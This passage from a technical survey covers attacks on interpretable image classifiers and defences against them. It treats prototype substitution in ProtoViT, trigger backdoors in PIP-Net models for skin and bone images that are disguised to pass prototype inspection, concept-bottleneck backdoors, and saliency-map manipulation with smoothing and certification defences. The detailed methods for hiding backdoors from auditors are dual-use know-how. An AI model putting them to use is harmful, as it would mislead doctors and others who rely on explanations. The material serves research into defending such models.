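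For the two more accurate encoders, unfamiliar birds made only slightly better prototypes than cars. This is surprising if a prototype helps because it shows part of a bird. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the search had a better chance of finding a close match among the 8,144 car photographs, which outnumbered the bird photographs four to one.

Cars are also easy to spot as forgeries, at least when the display shows the whole source photograph. Baniecki and Biecek point out that they might be harder to spot when the user sees only small patches. The unfamiliar birds seem a more practical deception, because a user would see two patches of plumage side by side and assume that both came from the same species, even though one came from a penguin.

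### What the car prototypes prove

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". They argue that people tell bird species apart by features unrelated to cars, so if the model can classify birds using car parts, its prototypes don't mean what they appear to mean. When they looked for similarities between the originals and the substitutes, they found that a black car door had replaced a black wing, a headlight had replaced a belly, and a dim car window had replaced a dark head. The model seemed to recognise one blue species, the lazuli bunting, mainly by matching blue feathers with blue paint. They add that even this account is only a guess about what the network has learned.

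Linear algebra suggests a less damaging explanation. Suppose an encoder describes a photograph by two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the species depends only on z₁. Someone replaces these numbers with the scores z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Neither score means anything in particular, but a new last layer can recover z₁ as half their sum. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version of this for concept bottleneck models. They took a linear classifier w on d features and tried to imitate it using only the scores along k randomly chosen directions. The average squared error is at most

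λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d

where λ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. Once there are as many random directions as features, the imitation is perfect, because the directions then span the whole space and w is some weighted sum of them.

ProtoViT has 2,000 prototypes, while its encoders describe a patch with 192 or 384 numbers, so the prototypes supply plenty of directions whether they come from birds, cars or a random number generator. The theorem doesn't cover ProtoViT exactly, because the model picks out the best-matching patches before it adds anything up. But it shows why accuracy can survive a change of prototypes if the attacker may also retrain the last layer. On this reading, swapping in car prototypes shows little about the original bird prototypes, which might have been sensible.

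The table gives some evidence against the extreme form of this view, that any varied set of vectors would do. When cars entered at the projection stage of normal training, accuracy fell by 12.5 points on average, even though the last layer was also free to adapt. With the closest car patches, it fell by only 3.6 points. The ten extra rounds of training that the attacked models received may explain part of the gap, but more likely the unrestricted search found better stand-ins for the original vectors, so the particular vectors do matter. An obvious control would be to repeat the attack with random vectors. If accuracy stayed at 85%, it would matter much less that the replacements were cars.

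The two readings have different consequences for what one can claim about a prototype network:

| Claim | If latent similarity has little human meaning | If a retrained last layer can use almost any varied prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| The displayed scores are the ones the model adds up | holds | holds |
| Two patches with a high score look alike to a person | fails | remains open |
| High accuracy is evidence that the prototypes make sense | fails | fails |

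The attack therefore does not refute Rudin's claim that the explanation consists of the model's actual computations. The manipulated network does compare the auklet's eye with a headlight, and it adds 3.23 times a weight to the score. But the attack shows that a network with good accuracy and real photographs as prototypes does not necessarily reason the way a birdwatcher does.

Evidence for the claim in the middle row has to come from elsewhere. The head-on-stomach experiment showed that a high score doesn't guarantee a visible likeness when someone has altered the input. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) found a problem even with unaltered images. In a vision transformer, as in ProtoPNet's encoder, a vector located at the bird's eye may also describe the rest of the bird. They separately encoded each region that a model used as evidence, removing every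 other patch, and measured how many species the model could still recognise. ProtoViT's accuracy on birds fell by 82 percentage points, almost to chance.

Some of this collapse probably occurred because the encoder had never processed isolated patches before. But retraining the last blocks under the same restriction recovered only part of the lost accuracy. In a pixel-level test, Tomczyk and colleagues covered an explained part with the image's mean colour, and the existing models still assigned that part 75% to 95% of its original evidence. So the two small pictures in a ProtoViT explanation leave out much of what the model compares. In the car example, too, the vector behind the headlight may describe the whole car, and the similar colour that seems to explain a match may contribute little to it.

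### Why PIP-Net escapes this attack

PIP-Net stores no reference vectors. For every patch, its encoder directly produces one value per prototype, and a softmax function normalizes these values so that raising one lowers the others. A prototype's presence in the image is its highest value in any patch. To show a user what a prototype stands for, the software searches a collection of images for the patches with the highest values for that prototype. Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge that their attack doesn't apply to PIP-Net, which has no projection step to exploit and no stored patch to replace. They leave the search for an equivalent attack to others.

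This immunity doesn't make PIP-Net's pictures more trustworthy. Someone who ran the search on photographs of cars would get pictures of cars, and no score or prediction would change, since the pictures play no part in the computation. The user therefore has to trust whoever chose the photographs. Projection prevents this kind of substitution, though Xu-Darme and colleagues note that it may reduce accuracy.

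### Backdoors in PIP-Net

Baniecki and Biecek attacked PIP-Net with backdoors instead, and chose medical images because doctors are a likely audience for such explanations. One set of models sorted photographs of skin lesions from the ISIC 2019 collection into benign and malignant, with every category except ordinary moles counted as malignant. The other sorted bone X-rays from the MURA collection into normal and abnormal. The trigger was one of four small patches placed in a random corner of the image, so the model had to learn sixteen combinations of patch and position.

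Both kinds of attack train the model further so that it gives the opposite diagnosis when a trigger is present. For the disguised backdoor, the training also keeps the latent representation of the triggered image close to the one the original model computed for the same image without the trigger. The red-herring version drops that requirement, so the explanation can shift towards evidence for the false diagnosis. The success rate in the table is the share of triggered images whose prediction changed.

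| Images and encoder | Disguised: accuracy without the trigger | Disguised: success | Red herring: accuracy without the trigger | Red herring: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 86.3% → 84.3% | 87.8% | 86.3% → 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 87.3% → 82.5% | 81.6% | 87.0% → 85.8% | 90.5% |
| Skin, ConvNeXt-T | 87.6% → 87.5% | 91.0% | 87.6% → 87.6% | 97.3% |
| Bone, ResNet-18 | 81.2% → 76.7% | 77.1% | 81.2% → 74.8% | 77.9% |
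| Bone, ResNet-50 | 82.2% → 76.9% | 74.6% | 82.2% → 79.5% | 84.5% |
| Bone, ConvNeXt-T | 82.6% → 80.2% | 83.6% | 82.6% → 82.2% | 95.8% |

ConvNeXt-T, the newest of the three encoders, was the most accurate and the easiest to attack. It lost almost no accuracy on skin lesions after the attack. The ResNets lost up to 6.4 points on bone X-rays, a drop that a customer who had the original accuracy figures would notice.

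"Disguised" means something weaker here than it did for saliency maps, because PIP-Net computes the prediction from the same presence values that make up the explanation. If pᵢ is the presence of prototype i before the trigger and pᵢ′ its presence afterwards, and the prototype has weight aᵢ for "malignant" and bᵢ for "benign", the balance between the two diagnoses shifts by

Σᵢ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ)(aᵢ − bᵢ)

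If no presence value changed, this sum would be zero and the trigger would have no effect. A working trigger in PIP-Net therefore always changes the full explanation, so it cannot be disguised perfectly. The attacker can only try to make the change small or plausible and to keep the display from highlighting the corner with the trigger. In the most complete disguise that Baniecki and Biecek show, a single new prototype appears on an innocent-looking part of the image and changes the decision.

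PIP-Net's display also makes the trigger harder to hide because it can show the evidence for both diagnoses. A user who checks the evidence for the original diagnosis to see why the network didn't predict "benign" might find the trigger there. Noppel and colleagues' backdoors in ordinary networks only had to control the explanation for the predicted class, while Baniecki and Biecek tried to control the explanations for all classes at once.

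They measured how far the latent representations had moved from those of the original model. On average, the trigger increased this distance by a factor of 1.3 in the disguised attack and 26 in the red-herring attack, as intended. But in all six settings, the red-herring attack moved the representations of clean images further than the disguised attack moved those of images with a trigger. Someone who had kept a copy of the original model could probably detect the red-herring attack without seeing a trigger.

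The success rates count only changed predictions, so they don't show how often the trigger stayed out of the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek give examples where it did, along with some failures, in which the prediction didn't change or the display highlighted the trigger. The failures tended to involve one particular corner or patch. An attacker who needs only one working trigger could avoid these, so the experiment may understate the danger. But a doctor might also have been able to spot a considerable share of the successful attacks from the display.

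PIP-Net is designed to abstain when an image contains none of its prototypes, but this safeguard didn't help. Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce the published results for it. Their models treated about 65% of bird photographs as ordinary skin or bone images, and never abstained on unfamiliar inputs.

### Why inspecting every prototype misses the trigger

Baniecki and Biecek went through all of the prototypes, as a careful buyer might before using the model, and saw no sign of the backdoor. This check is feasible because one of the backdoored skin models has only 70 prototypes, and the software can show the ten closest patches for each.

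The software can only show patches from the images it searches. Suppose a prototype reaches a presence of 0.99 on the trigger and 0.7 on patches of dark, uneven skin. If no image in the collection contains the trigger, the ten closest patches all show dark, uneven skin, and the prototype looks medically reasonable. These patches are correctly shown as the strongest matches in the collection, but the trigger would match more strongly. Adding more clean images wouldn't reveal the trigger, and adding images that contain it would require knowing what it looks like.

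The attacker has an advantage because the same party usually supplies both the model and the pictures, and can leave out the tampered images. If the buyer had the actual training data, including those images, searching it might reveal the trigger. This kind of inspection works better against accidental shortcuts because they are present in the supplied pictures, so a prototype that responds to one will display it.

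Checking the explanation of each new image as it arrives is more likely to expose the backdoor, because an image used in an attack contains the trigger. However, the attacker has designed the disguise to withstand this check.

### Whether concept bottleneck models are safer

Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters. They argue that an attacker can't swap the concepts in these models for car parts, because people have named and labelled them in advance. If such a model predicts a white wing, a user can check the photograph. They did not test this argument by attacking such a model.

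The first part of the argument depends on what the model passes to its last layer. The theorem by Srivastava and colleagues, which is about concept bottlenecks, implies that a model with enough concepts could be accurate even if every concept were random. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test that resembles the car experiment. The researchers trained models after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels no longer matched the pictures. "Hard" models, which pass on only a yes or a no for each concept, fell to chance accuracy or close to it. A label-free model, whose concept values come from software without human labels, stayed almost as accurate as before, because its last layer predicts the species from the exact values of the concepts, whatever their names. Setting all the concepts to their true values, which should help a model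 that uses the concepts as named, sharply lowered the label-free model's accuracy.

So a concept's name constrains a hard model but may barely constrain a label-free one. Baniecki and Biecek partly anticipated this when they named the automatic generation and labelling of concepts as a possible weak point. Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models that are limited to a few concepts per decision, such as five, because random concepts work only in large numbers. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) splits the decision into a tree of smaller ones, each with its own concepts, so random concepts would have to be numerous at every branching point.

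Input attacks are a more immediate difficulty. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) searched for small changes to an image that alter the reported concepts but not the predicted class. An erasure attack removes a reported concept, an introduction attack adds one, and a confounding attack does both. They tested handwritten digits, birds and knee X-rays, using 500 images from each collection and skipping those the model already got wrong. The table shows how often erasure succeeded. Because the X-ray concepts are graded, the table counts large changes in grade for them.

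| How the model was trained | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and classes together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts first, then classes | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| With the researchers' adversarial training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Training the concepts first gave some protection, perhaps because the concepts then pick up fewer accidental associations with the classes. Adversarial training helped much more, though almost a quarter of the attacks on bird images still worked. The confounding attack was the most destructive. On bird images, the lists of concepts reported before and after the attack shared only about a fifth of their combined entries, though the predicted species stayed the same.

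These attacks manipulate concepts in roughly the way Hoffmann and colleagues manipulated prototypes. Concepts have the advantage of names, which make errors easier to check. Anyone can see that a bird's wing isn't black, but in one of the X-ray examples the attack raised the score for a bone spur in the femur, and checking that would take a radiologist. The radiologist might have turned to the model for help with that very judgement. Someone would also have to check 112 concepts for each bird.

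Other researchers have found that concept bottlenecks make models more robust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, attribute the disagreement to different measurements. Sinha and colleagues measured whether the concepts stay the same, and a 2024 study by Rasheed and colleagues measured whether the class does. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack using a program that generates pictures of birds. They attacked either the numbers from which the program draws a picture or the concepts it puts in the picture. Compared with a standard classifier, the concept model kept its prediction more often when the numbers were attacked and less often when the concepts were. This suggests that a concept layer changes where a model is vulnerable without removing the vulnerability. However, the pictures were artificial and the concept layer had been added to an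 already trained network, so the result may not carry over to other designs.

### Backdoors in concept bottleneck models

*Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoor attacks on concept bottleneck models. The trigger is a particular combination of concept values. The attacker writes this combination into the concept labels of some training examples and changes their class to the target. The work appeared five months before Baniecki and Biecek's March 2025 paper, in which they wrote that nobody had yet studied such backdoors.

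In the bird dataset, the trigger used 20 of 116 concepts. When the attacker tampered with 10% of the training examples, the stronger version of the attack caused 93.0% of triggered cases to be classified as the target species, while accuracy on cases without the trigger fell from 80.7% to 75.5%. With 2% of the examples, the attack succeeded in 77.7% of cases and accuracy hardly changed. The attack was less successful on a collection of animal photographs, where it succeeded in 65.3% of cases at the 10% level.

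Lai and colleagues also showed three computer vision experts the concept values for 60 cases, half of them tampered, and asked them to identify the tampered ones. The experts' F1 scores were 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06. Calling every case tampered would have scored 0.67, and no expert did noticeably better. Three people are a small sample, but lists of over a hundred concepts, many of them subjective or badly labelled to begin with, are evidently hard to audit.

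These results don't yet show a working attack on a deployed model. In the tests, Lai and colleagues wrote the trigger directly into the concept values, which an outsider couldn't do. A real attacker would have to alter a photograph so that the model outputs those 20 values, and the researchers describe this as a separate problem on which they have only preliminary results. *Guarding the Gate* (2024), which proposes a defence called ConceptGuard, assumes the same kind of trigger. Sinha and colleagues' input attacks suggest that altering a photograph in this way is possible, although setting 20 chosen concepts at once is harder than erasing one.

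This backdoor isn't disguised either, since the trigger is part of the explanation. A disguised backdoor would have to change the predicted class while the list of concepts looked the same. In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) calculated how far the concept values of a model for 15 bird species must move before the predicted species changes. The average distance was 0.46. Spread evenly over the model's 312 concepts, that would be less than 0.03 for each on a scale from 0 to 1, so hardly any concept would switch between present and absent. Sridhar calculated the changes on the concept values themselves, which also leaves open whether an altered photograph can produce them.

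Sridhar also proposes a defence that supposedly raises the distance to more than 4,200. An attacker can't need a change that large, because two lists of 312 values between 0 and 1 are never more than √312, or about 17.7, apart. If any list makes the model predict a different species, a change of at most that size will reach it. A simpler protection against small shifts would be to round every concept to yes or no before the last layer uses it, as hard models do. The attacker would then have to push some concept across the threshold, and the user would see it change.

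## Theory of why saliency maps can be moved, and what limits the movement

A gradient map measures the slope of a network's output at one input, so the map can change while the output stays the same. Dombrowski and colleagues, who had altered a picture of a dog so that it produced the saliency map of a cat, explain how with geometry. Inputs that give the same output form a surface in the space of possible inputs, much as points at the same altitude form a contour line on a hiking map. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, just as the steepest way uphill is perpendicular to the contour line. To keep the output the same, an attacker has to move along the surface. A short step barely changes the gradient's direction where the surface is nearly flat, but where the surface bends sharply, a step of the same length turns the gradient and changes the saliency map.

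### A model with two inputs

A small function is enough to show the effect:

g = x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂)

Its gradient is (1, cos(100x₂)). At x₂ = 0 this is (1, 1), so both inputs look equally important. Moving x₂ from 0 to π/100, about 0.0314, leaves g unchanged because the sine is zero at both points. But the cosine goes from 1 to −1, so the gradient turns by a right angle to (1, −1), and x₂ now looks like evidence against the prediction. If x₂ were the brightness of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, this step would be 8 of 255 levels, the limit in the truck experiment.

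A map that ignores signs would look the same at both ends of the step. Halfway along, however, the gradient is (1, 0), and such a map would give x₂ no importance at all. (The output is 0.01 higher there, which the attacker can cancel by lowering x₁ by 0.01.)

The sine term adds or subtracts at most 0.01, yet it contributes as much to the gradient as x₁ does, because slope depends on height divided by width and the ripples are very narrow. Ripples so low that they change almost no predictions can therefore dominate a gradient map.

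### The curvature theorem

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn. They first divide the gradient by its length, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged, and call the result h. For two inputs p and p₀ on the same surface,

‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| d(p, p₀) ≤ βC d(p, p₀)

d is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two inputs, and λ is the largest curvature in that part of the surface. A curvature of 100 means the surface bends like a circle with a radius of 1/100. The second inequality applies to networks with softplus units, where β sets how sharply each unit bends and C depends on the network's weights.

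The theorem assumes that the part of the surface near p is in one piece and that the gradient there never becomes shorter than some positive length. The second derivative of a softplus unit is at most β/4, which limits how fast the gradient of the whole network can change. Dividing that limit by the length of the gradient gives the largest possible curvature, and adding up the turning along the path from p₀ to p gives the bound. The minimum length matters because the gradient is short where the output is almost flat, and a small change can then turn it through a large angle.

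In the worked example, the strongest curvature is 100 and the path along the curve is 0.0382 long, slightly longer than the straight line because the curve winds. The bound is therefore 3.82, while the actual change in h is 1.41. Two arrows of length 1 can't differ by more than 2, so the theorem doesn't rule anything out here. It restricts the attacker only when the path is shorter. For example, a path of 0.005 allows a change of at most 0.5, a turn of about 29 degrees.

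The bound is probably even looser for real networks. C contains products of the sizes of the weight matrices, so it can grow very quickly with the number of layers. In a ReLU network, the surface is made of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore use the theorem as a reason to lower β, not to certify any particular network. The theorem also helps explain how two nearly identical pictures can have very different maps, since the path between them along a winding surface may be much longer than the straight line.

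The theorem covers only the gradient map, but the researchers expect a similar theory to hold for LRP and related methods.

### Smoothing the explanation

SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies of the input works well on the ripples. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.03. The average of the cosine is then the original cosine multiplied by

e^(−(100 × 0.03)²/2) = e^(−4.5) ≈ 0.011

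Averaging leaves about 1% of the second component, because the noisy copies fall on rising and falling slopes about equally often. The first component stays the same, since the slope in x₁ is 1 everywhere. The step that turned the plain gradient by 90 degrees therefore turns the averaged gradient by a little over one degree, from (1, 0.011) to (1, −0.011).

These figures assume an average over infinitely many copies, but in practice people use between 10 and 50. With 50 copies, the second component would typically be off by about 0.1, roughly nine times what is left of the original signal. So the attacker would no longer control the second component, but it would still vary at random.

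Dombrowski and colleagues propose an alternative to SmoothGrad called β-smoothing. It replaces the network's ReLU units with softplus units that have a low β, usually around 1, and computes the explanation on this altered copy. The original network still makes the predictions. β-smoothing takes less computation because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs a pair of passes for every noisy copy of the input. For a single-layer network, the researchers prove that the two methods give the same result if the noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution. For deeper networks, they observed only that the maps look similar.

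In their tests, as they lowered β to smooth the explanation, the map of a manipulated picture stopped resembling the attacker's target and came to resemble the original map again. This worked for all six explanation methods, and adding more noise in SmoothGrad had the same effect. The researchers also attacked the smoothed explanations directly, since an attacker might know about the defence. The resulting maps resembled the target less than those from attacks on the plain methods, although the changes to the pictures were at least as large. However, most searches against β-smoothing ran for 500 steps or fewer, compared with 1,500 for most searches against the plain methods, so a longer search might do better.

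*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* compares SmoothGrad with plain gradient maps under attacks aimed at each method, with budgets from 2 to 16 brightness levels. Measured by cosine distance, the SmoothGrad maps changed 47% less on ImageNet photographs but only 11% less on the small CIFAR-10 pictures. The experiment used twice as much noise on ImageNet, relative to the brightness range, which may explain part of the difference.

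### What smoothing costs

The drawback is that a smoothed map describes a different model. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* proves that SmoothGrad gives exactly the gradient of a model whose output is the original model's average output over noisy copies of the input. In the worked example, that model is

x₁ + 0.00011 sin(100x₂)

Its output never differs from the original by more than 0.01, so the substitution usually does no harm. But suppose a bank approves a loan when g is at least 0.5, and an applicant has x₁ = 0.495 and x₂ = 0. Raising x₂ by 0.0157 increases g to 0.505 and reverses the decision. The smoothed map gives x₂ about 1% of the importance of x₁, so the applicant would not learn from it that x₂ mattered.

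The altered copy can also be a much worse model than the original. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, replaced the ReLU units of a trained ResNet-50 with softplus units, and its accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, which is chance level for their ten-class dataset. The gradient maps of this altered network hardly moved under attack. A vision transformer lost less accuracy, going from 67% to 59%. β-smoothing leaves predictions to the original network, so users would never see this loss of accuracy, but they would be looking at the explanation of a network that may no longer recognise anything. How bad this is depends on β, and the maps that Dombrowski and colleagues recovered from VGG-16 did resemble the originals.

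### Is the model fragile, or the method?

The worked example supports Ghorbani and colleagues' view that the truck's new map was correct, because raising x₂ slightly from 0.0314 lowers the output. On this view, a defence that changes only the explanation hides a fault in the network.

One reply is that people normally call a model fragile when small perturbations change its predictions. The model in the example is extremely robust to changes in x₂, since none can move g by more than 0.02, yet its gradient map turns by 90 degrees. Someone who asks why the model gave its output is asking about the output, and the sine term contributes exactly zero to it at both ends of the step. Dombrowski and colleagues add that they could undo the manipulation by changing only the explanation method, which should not have worked if the network were the only problem. Their opponents can answer that it worked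 only because the new map describes a different model.

Much of this disagreement is about scale. Sarpong and Commey trace many failures of explanation methods to choices the user never sees, including which neighbourhood of the input counts as local. A plain gradient map uses an infinitely small neighbourhood, while SmoothGrad uses one set by the width of its noise. In the example, the plain gradient correctly predicts the effect of changing x₂ by 0.001, but the smoothed gradient is a much better guide to a change of 0.1. Few users care about changes of a thousandth of the brightness range, so some of the blame belongs to the plain gradient method, which uses that scale without making it visible to them.

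The network also contributes to the movement of saliency maps. In ordinary image networks, unlike the function in the example, tiny perturbations change the predictions as well as the maps, and training against such perturbations makes the maps more stable. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* attacked the gradient maps of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and they changed only a third as much as those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

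### Training for steadier maps

Retraining avoids the main drawback of smoothing, because the user sees the map of the model that makes the decisions. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* proposes Smooth Surface Regularization, which penalises the sharpest bend in the training error as the input changes. Because the second derivative of a ReLU network is zero, the method uses an approximate formula that accounts for the final conversion of scores into probabilities. The researchers used a small network and 500 CIFAR-10 pictures to compare the method with adversarial training and with IG-NORM, an earlier method that penalises changes in Integrated Gradients during training.

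| Training | Change in the gradient map under attack (ordinary training = 100%) | Accuracy on training images | Hours per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth Surface Regularization | 64% | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial training | 79% | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 17% | 49.5% | 0.44 |

IG-NORM had by far the steadiest maps, but its network misclassified about half of the pictures it was trained on. The researchers found that the network learned slowly and depended heavily on the random starting weights, so longer training might have improved it. Their own method also loses accuracy when the penalty is strong. Tripling the penalty's weight reduced accuracy on the training images from 81% to 62%.

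They also argue that adversarial training should help because it shortens the gradients of the training error, and two gradients can't differ by more than twice the length of the longer one. But software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so shorter gradients don't necessarily make the displayed map steadier. Multiplying the function g by 0.001 would bring the two gradients a thousand times closer together, but the displayed map would still turn by 90 degrees. Checking whether the user would see a steadier map requires a measure of direction, such as the cosine distance used in the table.

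### Keeping the top pixels in place

Even a small change in the gradient's direction can change which pixels rank highest. If two pixels score 0.50 and 0.49, a change of just over 0.01 in one score can reverse their order, but if they score 0.50 and 0.10, it takes a change of more than 0.40. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compares two attacks on one image. After the attack that moved the map less, measured by distance, only 36% of the top 50 pixels were still in the top 50, compared with 92% after the other attack.

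They therefore train networks to reduce curvature and to widen the gaps between the most important features and the rest, a method they call R2ET. Their attack also targets the ranking directly. The table gives the share of top features that stayed on top, using the top 8 for the tables of personal data (Adult and COMPAS) and the top 50 for the digits, photographs and graphs.

| Training | Adult | COMPAS | Digits | CIFAR-10 | ADHD graphs |
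|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6% | 84.2% | 59.0% | 66.5% | 45.5% |
| Softplus units | 97.4% | 99.5% | 62.9% | 67.2% | 42.5% |
| Curvature penalty only | 87.1% | 82.6% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 58.2% |
| Wider gaps only | 97.5% | 91.0% | 82.8% | 67.3% | 60.7% |
| Wider gaps and curvature penalty | 92.1% | 92.0% | 85.7% | 75.0% | 71.6% |
| Adversarial training | 68.4% | 84.2% | 56.0% | 61.6% | 59.4% |

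No method was best on every dataset. On the personal data, the curvature penalty alone was slightly worse than ordinary training, which supports the argument about gaps. On the digits and CIFAR-10, it did about as well as the combination. Adversarial training looks poor partly because the researchers used a fast version with a single attack step, which they acknowledge is unstable.

A network can also look much more robust than it is if it is tested only with a weak attack. On the ADHD graphs, an attack that maximised the distance between the maps left 81.1% of the ordinary network's top features in place, while the ranking attack left only 45.5%.

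The "provable" part of the title needs some care. For features i and j with a gap of hᵢⱼ between their scores, Chen, Guo and colleagues state that the average gap on the way to any perturbed input within the budget ε is at least

hᵢⱼ − (ε/2)‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

where Hᵢ and Hⱼ are the derivatives of the two scores at the original input. The worked example breaks this rule. At x₂ = 0, both scores are 1 and both derivatives are zero, so x₂ should on average score at least as high as x₁ on the way to x₂ = 0.0314. In fact, its score averages 0 on that path and the score of x₁ stays at 1. The formula looks at the curvature only at the starting point and misses any bend further along. It may be a good training target, but it doesn't guarantee anything against an attack with a budget of realistic size.

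### Guiding the map towards the right region

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, argue that earlier defences can stabilise a model's saliency map even when the model relies on the wrong evidence, such as using grass to recognise cows. During training, they attack each image and penalise changes in both the prediction and the Grad-CAM map. They also reward maps that match a rough guide to where the important parts of the image are.

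They tested it on eight sets of photographs, four of them from wildlife cameras, with attacks that tried to change the predicted class. At one camera, accuracy under attack rose from 3.6% with ordinary training to 42.4%, while accuracy on clean photographs fell from 79.1% to 78.7%. Across all eight sets, accuracy on clean photographs fell by at most 1.1 percentage points, and training took 16% longer.

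These results are about predictions and don't show how far someone could move the map without changing the predicted class. The guide is also crude. It is just a greyscale copy of the photograph, used to avoid paying people to mark the important regions. The training therefore favours bright pixels, so a pale sky would count for more than a dark animal.

The researchers checked whether the highlighted regions mattered to the prediction, with mixed results. On images from the same camera, removing the highlighted region lowered the model's confidence by 58 points, compared with 43 under ordinary training, which suggests that the region mattered more. But keeping only that region lowered confidence by 52 points, compared with 15 under ordinary training, so the model also relied more on the rest of the image.

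### Larger steps in ordinary training

Mehrpanah and colleagues found that training a network with a higher learning rate can make its saliency maps steadier, without any special penalty. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. In a valley of the error function with curvature a, training at learning rate η settles at the bottom only if ηa is less than 2. Above 2, each step overshoots by more than the last. Doubling the learning rate therefore halves the sharpest curvature at which training can settle.

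That curvature describes how the error changes with the weights, whereas a saliency map depends on how the error changes with the input. The two are related because a layer multiplies its input by its weights, so for a given image, a small change to the input has the same effect as some small change to the weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a higher learning rate on average does not increase the curvature with respect to the input, and usually reduces it. Two of the conditions are that training has nearly converged and that a particular ratio of signal sizes in the layers does not fall as the learning rate rises.

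They trained networks from scratch on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Sensitivity in the table is the largest change their attack could cause in a gradient map of length 1, minus a penalty for changing the output. The right-angle turn in the worked example would score 1.41.

| Training | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, sensitivity | Vision transformer, accuracy | Vision transformer, sensitivity |
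|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Higher learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Softplus units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |

For ResNet-50, the higher learning rate cut the largest turn from about 36 degrees to 6 and raised accuracy by six points. The penalty on the input gradient reduced the turn equally well but took about four times as long to train. The gain in accuracy shows that the ordinary networks were evidently not trained as well as they could have been. Published comparisons of defences may have the same flaw, and Mehrpanah and colleagues complain that researchers seldom report how much the learning rate matters. They have not yet tested the effect on full ImageNet or on pretrained transformers.

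The benefit often doesn't carry over to attention maps, a common way to explain transformers. A transformer divides the picture into patches, and each patch draws information from the others in proportion to its attention weights. A softmax function makes these weights add up to 1. No attack could change the map if every patch always received the same weight. But if one patch can receive nearly all the weight, an attacker may be able to shift it to another patch, which changes the map by up to 1.41. Entropy is high when the weights are even and low when they are concentrated, and the researchers prove that an attacker can change the map more as the lowest possible entropy falls.

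Higher learning rates produce larger weights in the attention layers, which allow lower entropy. So a higher learning rate, which steadies a transformer's gradient map, can make its attention map easier to move. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the softmax so that attention weights no longer had to add up to 1, a higher learning rate steadied the attention maps too. This result depended heavily on the replacement function. The change also requires training from scratch, because weights from an existing transformer no longer fit.

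### Certificates

A certificate rules out every attack whose perturbation is below a stated size, so how useful it is depends on that size. Most certificates for saliency maps measure this size by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A perturbation that changes each of the 150,528 values in a colour photograph by 8 levels, the limit in the truck experiment, has a length of 12.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

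*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* proves a guarantee for SmoothGrad. If the model's output always stays between −F and F, a perturbation can change the map by at most 2F/σ² times the perturbation's length, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With F = 1 and σ = 0.2, the factor is 50, so the guarantee allows a perturbation of length 12.2 to change the map by up to 610. The smoothed gradient can never be longer than about 4, so the guarantee places no useful limit on an attack of that size.

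Certificates for the ranking of pixels do better. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) calculated how many of the top k pixels must remain in the top k. Two variants of SmoothGrad gave certificates that ruled out nothing. The researchers then changed the averaging so that, in each noisy copy, the highest-scoring pixels count as 1 and most of the others as 0. This change stops a few extreme values from dominating the average, and it gave meaningful certificates even for ImageNet photographs. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) instead draws the noise evenly from a region around the input, after finding that an earlier general theorem about smoothing was too loose to be useful for saliency maps.

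These certificates produce one number for a whole image. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They compute the map for 100 noisy copies of the image and label each pixel in each copy as important if it is among the top K percent. If they can be statistically confident that a pixel would get the same label in more than a share τ of all possible copies, they certify that label. Otherwise the pixel stays grey. A certified pixel keeps its majority label under every perturbation shorter than

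R = σΦ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With their values of σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, R is 0.10. The proof works because a perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the old and new clouds overlap heavily if the shift is small compared with the noise. A label that holds for 75% of the copies still holds for at least half of them after a shift of 0.10.

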